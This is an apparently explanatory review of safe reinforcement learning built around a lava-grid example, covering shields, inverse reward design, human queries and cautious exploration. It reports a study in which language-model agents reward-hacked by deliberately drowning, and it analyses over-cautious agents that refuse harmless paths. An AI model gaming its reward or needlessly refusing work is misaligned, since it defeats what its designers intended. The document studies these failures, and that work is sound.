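
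*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on 50 grids of 12 × 12 cells with randomly placed lava. The agents had to find a sword and a shield before approaching a monster. They were tested on new grids with lower and higher lava densities, always with a possible route to success. The agents saw the full map so that the tests would focus on reasoning rather than on interpreting complicated observations.

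In one set of experiments, about 3 percent of the proposed targets were states that could not exist. Another 5 percent were real states that the agent could no longer reach, such as one in which it had not yet picked up the sword it was carrying.

The second network estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g under the agent's policy. After a move from s to s′, it updates its estimate using

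D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. If the target is the goal on the running grid, the short path gives a distance of 6, while moving right from the start gives infinity because the agent enters lava.

An agent's ordinary experience can never include an impossible target, so Zhao and colleagues also trained the second network on targets that the first network had generated. The agents then chose fewer impossible targets and performed better on new grids.

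This check detects plans that cannot reach the goal, but it does not detect plans that are too dangerous. If q were 0.10, the short path could still reach the goal, even though 27 percent of trips along it would end in lava. The agent would therefore still need an estimate of path risk.

### Language models on lava grids

Language models bring general knowledge to a new grid, including what lava is. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models on text versions of the "AI Safety Gridworlds". They gave each model the grid as characters, with "A" for the agent, along with the four possible moves and up to four previous steps, and asked it to reason before choosing a move.

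The researchers did not explain the goal, rewards or hazards in the prompt, to avoid triggering the models' memory of a published benchmark. The models often inferred what the symbols meant anyway, including that "L" stood for lava.

The test covered 100 episodes from five random seeds, with a limit of 50 steps. These were the results on lava world, where the best possible score is about 40:

| Model | Average reward | Estimated share of trips that reached the goal |
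|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | about a fifth |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | about a fifth |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | almost none |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | about half |

Çağatan and Zhao give average rewards, not success rates. The estimates in the last column assume that each trip scored about 40 or −55, the rewards in the paper's examples of a success and a lava death. A trip that ran out of time would score about −50, so these estimates can't distinguish timeouts from deaths.

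In one failed trip, GPT-5-mini moved right along the row below the lava to reach the gap beyond it. At step 5, it moved up because it had miscounted its column and placed itself directly beneath the gap. It was still beneath lava, so the move ended the episode. The model had correctly identified lava as dangerous and planned a sensible route. A simple program that checked the cell above could have blocked the move.

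On island navigation, by contrast, all four models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the maximum. Recognizing a hazard on one map therefore does not guarantee that a model will track its position correctly on another.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their algorithm sampled several attempts at the same task and reinforced the ones that scored better than the rest. On lava world, the models started with average rewards between −52 and −60 and improved steadily, with similar gains on validation runs. But the published environment has only three maps, so the results are weak evidence that the models would avoid lava on arbitrary layouts.

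The same training also led the smaller models to mistake water for the goal on island navigation, because entering either one ends the episode. The agent's own reward has no direct penalty for water, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run, but this did not happen consistently.

Other tests also gave mixed results. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) includes an example in which a multimodal model identified lava ahead and turned before moving forward. The example was chosen to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how often the model avoids lava. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) found that language models frequently misread the layout of text-based grid games. In games they lost, the models bumped into walls for an average of 137 consecutive steps, compared with 14 in games they won.

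Training can also leave a language model with too few alternatives. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on unfamiliar grids such as FrozenLake made single attempts more successful but did not increase the range of problems solved over repeated attempts. An agent that has practiced only one route may have no useful alternative if lava blocks that route.

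A written rule can apply to many layouts without relying on a practiced route. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language-model agent used simple danger warnings to develop the rule that it should treat every "W" cell as a wall and prefer a longer safe path. The rule works wherever "W" has the same meaning, but the agent still has to locate the cells correctly. It would not have prevented GPT-5-mini's accident, because that model already treated lava as off-limits but miscounted the columns.

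## What if the agent does not know which terrain is dangerous?

An agent can know exactly where its moves lead and still walk into a hazard if it doesn't know that the terrain is harmful. Suppose a designer trains an agent on grids without lava and writes a reward that covers only the goal, the moves and the kinds of ground on those grids. On a map with lava, a program that applies this reward literally will usually treat the missing value for lava as 0. In the running example, the agent would then go straight along the bottom row, through all three lava cells, because that takes only 4 moves.

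### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the setting the designer had in mind. Their method, inverse reward design (IRD), works as follows:

1. The agent describes each path by a list of counts, φ, such as the number of moves and of cells of each terrain. A reward is a list of values, w, one for each count, so a path earns w·φ, the sum of each count times its value.
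2. The agent works out how it would behave in the training grid under the stated reward. Call the resulting counts φ̃.
3. It assumes that designers tend to state rewards that lead to good behavior in the training grid. If the true values are w, the probability that the designer states this particular reward is exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w). Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated.
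4. It multiplies this probability by the prior for w to get a posterior.

For example, suppose the training grid was the one from the running example, with grass in place of the lava. The designer could have given grass a value of 0, which sends the agent straight across in 4 moves, or −2, which sends it around in 6. The designer chose −2. With β = 1, a designer who didn't mind grass would make that choice 12 percent of the time, and one who minded it by 2 points per cell would make it 98 percent of the time. If both were equally likely at first, the agent's probability that the designer minds grass is now 89 percent.

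The same calculation tells the agent nothing about lava. No path in the training grid crosses any, so lava's count is 0 under every reward the designer could have stated, and its value drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w). The posterior for lava is the same as the prior. (This assumes that the prior treats the values of lava and grass as independent.)

### Lava worth 0 or −50

Suppose the agent is left with two equally likely values for lava, 0 and −50. If the value is 0, lava is like ordinary floor. If it is −50, entering lava also ends the episode, as usual. Assume the agent knows that q is 0.01.

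| Route | Return if lava is harmless | Return if lava is harmful | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the lava | 46 | −51 | −2.5 | −51 |
| Short path | 44 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
| Detour | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

An agent that averages over the possibilities takes the short path, which scores half a point higher on average, while an agent that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Either approach is far better than following the literal reading, which means risking 97 points to save two moves.

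An agent that averages over the possible values will walk straight through the lava if it puts the probability of harm below about 2 percent. An agent that plans for the worst case will still take the detour, provided the harmful value is among those it considers. In practice, programs consider only a limited sample of values drawn from the posterior. With a 2 percent chance of harm, a sample of ten would miss the harmful value 82 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it 13 percent of the time.

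### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid-world with four terrain types: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the agent entered lava.

In the direct condition, the agent could read each cell's terrain from the map, including lava. One test added lava that the stated reward didn't account for. In another, the agent had two sensors that always agreed during training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. An agent that took the stated reward literally could walk into lava because that reward relied on the wrong sensor. The IRD agent couldn't tell from the training map which sensor the designer cared about, so it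 headed for a target on which both agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that IRD reliably avoided both problems.

The latent condition was more realistic, because nothing on the map was labeled as lava. For each cell, the agent received 50 numbers drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, but forgot that lava might exist. One version of the reward came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 sample cells, and the other used a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target.

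With the linear formula, the results were much like those in the direct condition. Many different formulas would have fitted the training terrain equally well but given lava different values, so worst-case planning avoided it. The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It had to give each lava cell a terrain label, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target. The IRD agent planned on the classified map, where such a cell no longer looked unusual.

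The planner worked better when it took the worst value at each step instead of once for the whole path. A single sampled reward is unlikely to give every terrain its worst value, but at least one of the samples will probably do so for lava. The drawback is extra caution, as in the earlier example of two theories that each made a different cell slippery.

Lavaland is a small test with a simulated designer. Only one cell in 20 was lava, so the agent could usually find a familiar way around. IRD also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the map encoded terrain as colors, for instance, probably no linear formula would give each terrain its right value.

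### Asking about imagined trips

A person who knows what lava is could tell the agent that it is dangerous, if the agent asked about the right situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that asks a person about trips nobody has made. It first learns from recorded trips how the environment responds to actions. Then it invents trips, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats.

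ReQueST generates four kinds of hypothetical trip: those on which the networks' predictions differ most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like earlier trips. The high-reward trips expose hazards for which the networks wrongly predict high reward.

In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training and in the upper right during testing. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used only questions about trips the agent had actually made in training. They recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents crashed 75 percent of the time.

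That comparison was deliberately lopsided because an agent that starts next to the goal has little reason to visit the trap. The labels also came from a program that knew the true reward. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with a cliff edge while trying not to fall off. In another 10 hours of work, one contractor per round watched imagined clips and drew a curve rating each moment.

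The resulting agent ate two of the three apples in the arena on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times.

Both studies assume that a person can recognize the danger in a clip. Rahtz and colleagues add that the recordings should include situations close to the unsafe ones, but not every task has such situations. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. In the lava problem, the recordings must include lava, at least from a distance, because a model trained on trips without any would not include it in its imagined clips.

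### Remembering each accident

If nobody can warn the agent, it can still avoid repeating a mistake. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every state-action pair that turned out to be catastrophic, and the shield forbids those pairs from then on. On the running grid with q = 0, four moves lead into lava, so the agent can die at most four times before the shield is complete.

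The test used LavaGrid, a series of navigation tasks in which about 94 percent of episodes have no lava. When a lava cell does appear, it is red 94 percent of the time, blue 5 percent and purple 1 percent. The agent couldn't see the lava. It received only a code for the layout it was facing, so it couldn't apply what it had learned about one lava cell to another. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for entering lava.

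Only the agent with the shield consistently reached the best policy, and it never made the same mistake twice. Each of the others repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they learned to hardly move. When ten agents shared one shield, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate shields.

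Shperberg and colleagues name three strong assumptions: the environment is discrete, the list of mistakes fits in memory, and the agent finds out which action caused each catastrophe. Random slips make the last assumption harder to meet. If q is 0.01 and the agent slips into the lava once while moving right from a cell above it, the shield could ban that move forever, even though the whole short path carries only a 3 percent risk. If the lava moves to a different cell, the list doesn't protect against it until an agent falls in again.

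A written rule, like the earlier one about "W" cells, also covers cells that the agent hasn't tried. Another rule that the agents wrote in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* was that certain cells are dangerous to enter from the north. The agents found safe behavior within 5 to 15 episodes. The method still worked with some false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, performance fell by 15 percent on average, but by 59 percent in one environment.

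### Finding the fatal move from labeled trips

Often a supervisor can tell that a trip went wrong but not which move was to blame. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train a network to work this out from trips labeled only safe or unsafe. For each step, the network outputs a factor between 0 and 1. The product of these factors is the predicted probability that the trip has stayed safe:

P(safe) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T.

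Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. If an unsafe trip has the factors 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, its probability of being safe is 0.049, almost entirely because of the third move. Moves that also appear in many safe trips end up with factors near 1. The agent then learns a policy that keeps the average of P(safe) above a chosen level, such as 0.9. The method assumes that later steps can't undo a violation, which is true of lava.

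Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks in which the safety rule was a hidden limit of 25 on total cost. In an earlier version of the paper, the average cost stayed within that limit on all 12. On the eight robot tasks from one benchmark suite, the average ranged from 11.3 to 24.1, and the method used between 2,749 and 5,830 labeled trips per task. The total number of labels was higher, because the researchers had already trained the network on existing labeled recordings until it was about 95 percent accurate. A program with access to the hidden costs supplied the labels in these tests, though the researchers also ran a small study with human feedback.

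The network can identify a dangerous step only if the labelled trips distinguish it from other steps. If every safe trip on the running grid took the detour and every unsafe one entered lava from the middle row, the network might attribute the danger to the step onto the middle row. Adding safe trips along the short path would correct this. If no trip had entered lava, the labels would contain no evidence that lava is dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tries to remove the need for unsafe examples and demonstrates a learned collision-avoidance rule for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

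### When the unfamiliar is harmless

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid harmless and even valuable things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their agent would steer around a giant pot of gold as carefully as around lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, saw some of this behavior on 12 × 12 grids, where cautious agents stayed near the start while they were still unsure of the reward. He calls the problem "blindness to success".

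Suppose walls close the top and middle rows of the running grid, and new blue tiles cover the three cells between the start and the goal. There is a 90 percent chance that the tiles are harmless and a 10 percent chance that they are as bad as lava. Crossing them returns 46 if they are harmless and −51 if they are not, for an average of 36.3, and stopping returns 0. An agent that maximizes average return will cross. A worst-case agent will stop on every trip, so it will never learn whether the tiles are harmless.

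Agents that judge safety by familiarity have the same weakness. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) scores a state by how likely it is to appear in expert demonstrations, so a harmless tile that no expert crossed would look suspicious. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), telling opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment requires additional modeling assumptions. The training grids don't distinguish lava from gold, so any remedy has to add outside information or assumptions, or accept some risk.

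A milder penalty for uncertainty is one such compromise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble of models or a group of simulated annotators disagrees about it. In Liampas's comparison, subtracting the variance of the reward once worked better than subtracting it 100 times or using the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. But the right strength depends on the reward's units. For the blue tiles, subtracting the standard deviation of 29 leaves 7 points, so the agent crosses, while subtracting the variance of 847 keeps it at the start.

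The agent can also compare each path with a baseline known to be acceptable. A worst-case planner needs some reference point because the zero point of a reward is usually arbitrary. If the start state counts as 0 under every possible reward, the agent will stay there whenever it is unsure enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results in Lavaland by comparing paths with the agent's average behavior on the training map. They suspect this worked because the test maps usually still offered a similar path.

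This baseline removes irrelevant uncertainty about familiar terrain, but it doesn't get the agent to cross the blue tiles. The training behavior never crosses blue tiles, so its value is the same whether or not they are harmless. Subtracting it lowers the values of crossing and stopping by the same amount, so an agent that plans for the worst case still stops.

The baseline can instead be the best return any agent could get if a given reward were the true one. Regret is the shortfall from that return, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the earlier table, the best return is 46 if lava is harmless and 42 if it is harmful. The short path's largest regret is 2 and the detour's is 4, so an agent using minimax regret takes the short path, whereas one using worst-case planning takes the detour. For the blue tiles, the largest regret is 51 for crossing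 and 46 for stopping, so the agent stops. If the harmful value were −40 instead of −50, the agent would cross even if the tiles were 99 percent likely to be harmful, because minimax regret ignores probabilities.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use regret to choose training grids. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Training on the layouts where the agent's regret is highest exposes it to the rare ones where the cheese is elsewhere. They proved that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum can't lose much by pursuing the wrong goal, whatever the mix of available layouts. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on random layouts, though it sometimes failed too.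 However, they assume that the reward is correct on the rare layouts, so their method wouldn't help a designer who forgot to penalize lava.

An agent could get some of the missing information from the reason behind a preference. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that watches people keep coffee away from a laptop. The robot might conclude that it should avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from things that water can damage. An agent that understood such reasons could judge objects it had never seen. It would recognize that lava destroys robots, and would have no reason to avoid blue tiles. It would still rely on general knowledge, which could be wrong about a new material.

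The most direct solution is for the agent to ask. If a reliable person can tell it whether the blue tiles are dangerous, it crosses when they are harmless and stops when they aren't, for an average return of 41.4. That is about 5 points more than an agent gets by averaging over the possibilities, and about 41 more than it gets by planning for the worst case.

Asking takes a person's time, so the agent should ask only when the answer could change its plan. In *MINT*, Fang, Imani and Lan (2026) train an agent on many possible properties of unknown objects. When the agent meets such an object, it estimates how much the value of its best action varies across those properties. If the value varies a lot, the agent works out which yes-or-no questions would resolve the uncertainty, and a language model helps to word them. In grid-worlds, modified Atari games and a simulated search-and-rescue task,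 the agent earned nearly as much reward as an expert by asking one to three questions per object.

Liampas combined questions with cautious planning. His agent had to learn the values of new terrain features that appeared in each batch of grids, and needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance. The answers came from a program that had access to the true reward, and he notes that a person would find it hard to judge a reward from its numbers alone. Fang and colleagues' method requires designers to list in advance the properties that might matter, so the agent won't ask whether a terrain dissolves wheels if that property isn't on the list.

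Sometimes nobody knows which tiles are dangerous, and the agent can learn only by going near them or stepping on one. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) scores each path on how much it would reduce uncertainty about hidden hazards and, separately, on the risk that the robot fails along the way. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) rewards an agent for moving toward the edge of an uncertain region and turns it back if it goes too far. This works if the edge reveals something about the interior. If observing the blue tiles from nearby reveals nothing, the agent has to step on one to find out, with a 10 percent chance of not returning.

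## What should the agent do after rejecting a path, and how can it learn to reject fewer?

After rejecting a path, an agent can take the next-best route, stop, hand control to a backup policy or ask a person. How many of these options it has depends on where it is when it rejects the path.

### Rejecting while a safe exit remains

At the start of the running grid, the agent can safely reject the short path. It takes the detour on the open grid and stays where it is on the walled one.

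Once the agent stands above the lava, it can no longer stop safely, because its only actions are the four moves and any of them could end in lava. If the designers added a "wait" action, the agent could stay there without slipping, but it would lose a point each turn and would still risk a slip when it left. After 20 clean exits, even climbing to the top row has a worst-case risk of 0.139, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 should have turned back one cell earlier, when it could still reach the top row at no risk.

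A shield needs a rule for states where every action exceeds the risk tolerance. The blocker that Kenton and colleagues tested ended the episode, which a physical robot near a hazard can't do. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* can fall back on the safest action available. Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows every action whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest. In the first cell above the lava, this rule would let the agent go up or left, each with a risk of 0.139, but not right, with a risk of 0.259. Both rules always leave the agent a move, but its risk may be well over the tolerance.

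### Backup policies

A backup policy is a simple controller that somebody trusts to keep the agent safe, even if it earns little reward. On the running grid, it could be "climb to the top row and stay there". Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use one to decide when to intervene. Their agent learns how its environment responds with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose predictions come with error estimates that widen where data are scarce. At every step, the shield does the following:

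1. It predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and the backup policy then took over for a fixed number of steps.
2. For each of those steps, it draws a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability.
3. If all the regions avoid the hazards and the last one lies where the backup policy can keep the agent safe indefinitely, the agent takes its proposed action.
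4. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

This check rejects a move while the agent still has a way out. On the running grid, the agent would run the check in the cell above the start, before stepping right. The predicted path would expose the agent to one possible slip and then follow the safe top row, so a shield with a tolerance below the worst-case risk of 0.139 would reject the move.

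The guarantee comes from adding up the chance of failure allowed at each step. In a test on Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward without falling, each step was allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the theorem guaranteed at least a 90 percent chance of a safe episode. The guarantee assumes that the designers supply the backup policy and a region where it always works, that the agent starts in that region, and that the learned model's error estimates are accurate.

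Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten control tasks, with five runs each. By the end of training, every shielded agent was safe in all its test episodes. The table compares the shield with PPO-Lag on four of the tasks. PPO-Lag is a common method that limits the average amount of unsafe behavior and needs no backup policy.

| Task | Return, shield | Safe episodes, shield | Return, PPO-Lag | Safe episodes, PPO-Lag |
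|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88% |
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 100% | 171.0 | 81% |
| Get around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 100% | 624 | 0% |

The Hopper result is less impressive than it looks because the shield intervened at every step. The learned policy never controlled the robot, which earned its 1,000 points for staying upright. With a poor backup policy or a small safe region, this kind of shield can reject nearly every proposed action. The agents also broke the safety rules early in training, before their models' error estimates had become accurate. The robot that left its pan of wax on the hotplate shows why someone also has to test the backup policy on the actual task.

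### Asking a person

Suppose the agent is on the walled grid, where q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10, and its tolerance is 0.2. The short path is safe if q is 0.02 but not if q is 0.10, so a worst-case rule makes the agent stop. If it asks someone who has tested the floor, half the time it will learn that q is 0.02 and take the path, which returns 38.2 points on average. Asking therefore adds about 19 points to the expected return of one trip, and 100 times as much if the agent has to cross the same floor 100 times. On the open grid, asking adds nothing, because the detour returns 42 points, which is more than the short path returns for either value of q.

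In their 2020 paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter analyzed an agent that plans for the worst of a set of plausible models and can defer at any step to a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Under an assumption about the models the agent considers, they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Its performance also comes to at least match the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. The agent is theoretical and is defined without regard to limits on computing power. It also isn't guaranteed to outdo the mentor, so an agent whose mentor always takes the detour may never try anything else.

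In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how many questions an agent needs to ask. They scored the agent by its chance of getting through all rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in each round. They proved that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a steady rate forever.

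The agent can do better if it can apply an answer to similar situations and the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. For that case, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose rate of asking and shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero. If the number of questions were the square root of the number of rounds, for example, the agent would ask 100 in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. Later work by Plaut and co-authors extends the approach to any MDP, including those with moves the agent can't undo.

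### The trap of caution

Without a mentor, a cautious agent can get stuck rejecting a path. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a record of 20 clean exits, the agent on the running grid rejects the short path, and it would need 41 clean exits to accept it. But if it takes the detour or stops, it makes no more exits, so its record stays at 20 and it will reject the path on every later trip, even if q is 0.

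A worst-case shield treats this floor the same as one known to be slippery, because it uses only the upper bound on q. That bound is 0.139 after 20 clean exits and nearly the same after about 120 slips in 1,000 exits. The lower bounds are 0 for the first floor and about 0.10 for the second. More data would probably reduce the upper bound enough for the shield to allow the first floor, but never the second.

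The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoided this problem because their data came from a simulator. An agent that learns on the real floor has to gather its own data while its current shield restricts its actions.

### A shield that learns with the agent

Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the agent learns. The agent starts with no data, learns by trial and error, and counts where its moves lead. Every 1,000 episodes, the program recalculates the transition probabilities and builds a new shield. The shield has a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 5 percent.

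By default, the program starts with a wide interval for each probability and narrows it with a simple formula. If the interval for a slip runs from nearly 0 to 1, its upper end after N clean exits is 10/(10 + N), which is 0.33 after 20 exits and 0.05 after 190. These intervals have no statistical guarantee. The study also tried intervals with a guarantee, which need more data, and a single point estimate.

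The point estimate was cautious here. With the settings used, it gives the two possible outcomes of an untested move equal probability, and after 20 clean exits its value for q would still be 0.24, above the exact 95 percent bound. In one recorded run on a task called antlion, the agent using this estimator hardly left the area around its start.

The study compared 21 configurations and ran each one 100 times. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities exactly from the true transition probabilities, worked out how often the final policy would be unsafe. These are the averages for the default robust shield:

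| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | get around a predator, with slips toward it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | reach goals of different value and avoid holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | choose between a safe road and a risky one that pays more | 5.12 | 0% |
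| Gravity | visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 9.57 in the crossroads environment, but 40.1 percent of its episodes were unsafe. In the gravity environment it earned 30.35, and 99.2 percent of its episodes were unsafe despite a penalty for crashing. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 in gravity and 4.5 percent of episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, the agent was about as safe but earned less than half as much, so most of that shield's extra caution was due to missing data. In the aircraft environment, the rate of unsafe episodes with the learned shield exceeded the shield's 5 percent tolerance.

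The length of the lookahead made a large difference in two environments:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, the two-road test described earlier, the danger probably lies mostly toward the far end of the road. If it were spread evenly over the 100 steps, the first 75 would carry a 32 percent risk, and a shield that checked only those steps would have detected it.

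The results also depended on how often the program rebuilt the shield, but no setting was best everywhere. Each table cell gives the reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

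Crossroads gave 5.12 and 0 percent at every setting. Each new shield changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adapt its policy. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, rewards fell for a while after an update.

### Why the cautious shield was sometimes less safe

In aircraft, robust shields unexpectedly did not produce safer agents than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and collects data about it, which narrows the intervals for that route while those for other routes stay wide. The familiar route then ranks as safest under a robust shield, which keeps the agent on it even if a safer one exists.

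For example, suppose the agent has slipped on 5 of 100 exits on a familiar floor and on none of 5 exits on an unfamiliar one. The upper bounds on the slip rates are about 0.10 and 0.45, so a robust shield favors the familiar floor, even if the unfamiliar one never causes a slip. An optimistic shield compares the lower bounds, which favor the unfamiliar floor, so the agent can try it and learn more about its slip rate. If that floor turns out to be bad, the agent will slip while learning this.

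Brorholt and colleagues therefore also let the agent explore outside the shield. On 5 percent of its steps, it picks at random from all available actions, including ones the shield forbids. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had accepted one route. In the antlion and gravity environments, this kept it from finding better routes. In some other environments, the restriction made no significant difference.

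Suppose the agent on the running grid normally takes the detour and needs 41 clean exits before its shield will accept the short path at a tolerance of 0.2. Random moves will put it above the lava on about 5 percent of trips, so it needs roughly 800 trips. During those trips it will also walk straight into the lava from the start cell about 10 times, even though it already knows that this move is fatal. If q is 0.02, deliberately making the 41 exits would cause fewer than one slip on average. Brorholt and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform random choice with one that favors states and actions the agent has rarely tried.

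### Being able to return

More deliberate exploration needs a standard for how far the agent may go. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let an agent follow an exploration policy only if it can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability when recalled at a random time. They point out that most exploration methods assume the agent can reach any state from any other, and so can undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash.

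Safety depends partly on how often the agent uses a cell or move, so a list of safe cells and moves is not enough. Suppose q is 0.05 and the agent must have at least a 90 percent chance of getting home. If it steps above the lava and back once, its chance is 95 percent, which is acceptable. If it does so three times, its chance falls to 86 percent, which is below the requirement.

The agent also needs enough information to choose a safe way back. Suppose it knows that one of two exits from a cell is safe and the other always leads into lava, but doesn't know which is which. A safe way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of choosing it.

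Averaging over the possibilities can mislead too. For example, the way home might lead through a door that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through, but in reality there is a 50 percent chance that it never will.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a lower bound on the chance of returning. The program plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move:

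penalty = sum over s′ of the average of max(0, p̄(s′) − p(s′)),

where p(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ under one plausible model and p̄(s′) is its average over all of them. Let q be 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, and suppose the agent is one exit away from home. Its average chance of getting there is 0.9. The lava and the home cell each contribute 0.05 to the penalty, so the bound is 0.8. With a required level of 0.85, the agent would refuse to visit this cell although the visit meets the standard. The method never accepts a policy that falls short, but it forbids some good ones. It was fast enough for grids of up to 50 × 100 cells.

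### Expanding from what is known to be safe

An agent can often come to accept a rejected path by first taking smaller risks that it already accepts. In the walled grid, with 20 clean exits and a tolerance of 0.2 per trip, the worst-case risk is 0.362 for the short path but 0.139 for a single exposure. The agent can therefore go up, step above the lava, step back and stop. After seven such trips without a slip, it has 27 clean exits and can accept two exposures per trip. After seven more trips with two exposures each, again without a slip, it has 41 and can accept the short path. (This ignores the stricter bound needed for repeated checks.) The 14 trips lose 56 points in moves, and at q = 0.02 each later trip along the short path earns 38 on average.

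This only works if the agent starts with enough knowledge. With fewer than 14 clean exits on record, even one exposure exceeds the tolerance, so the agent can never begin. The tolerance also applies to each trip separately, so risk accumulates as the agent learns. Over the 21 additional exits, the chance of at least one slip is 35 percent at q = 0.02 and would be 96 percent if q were 0.139.

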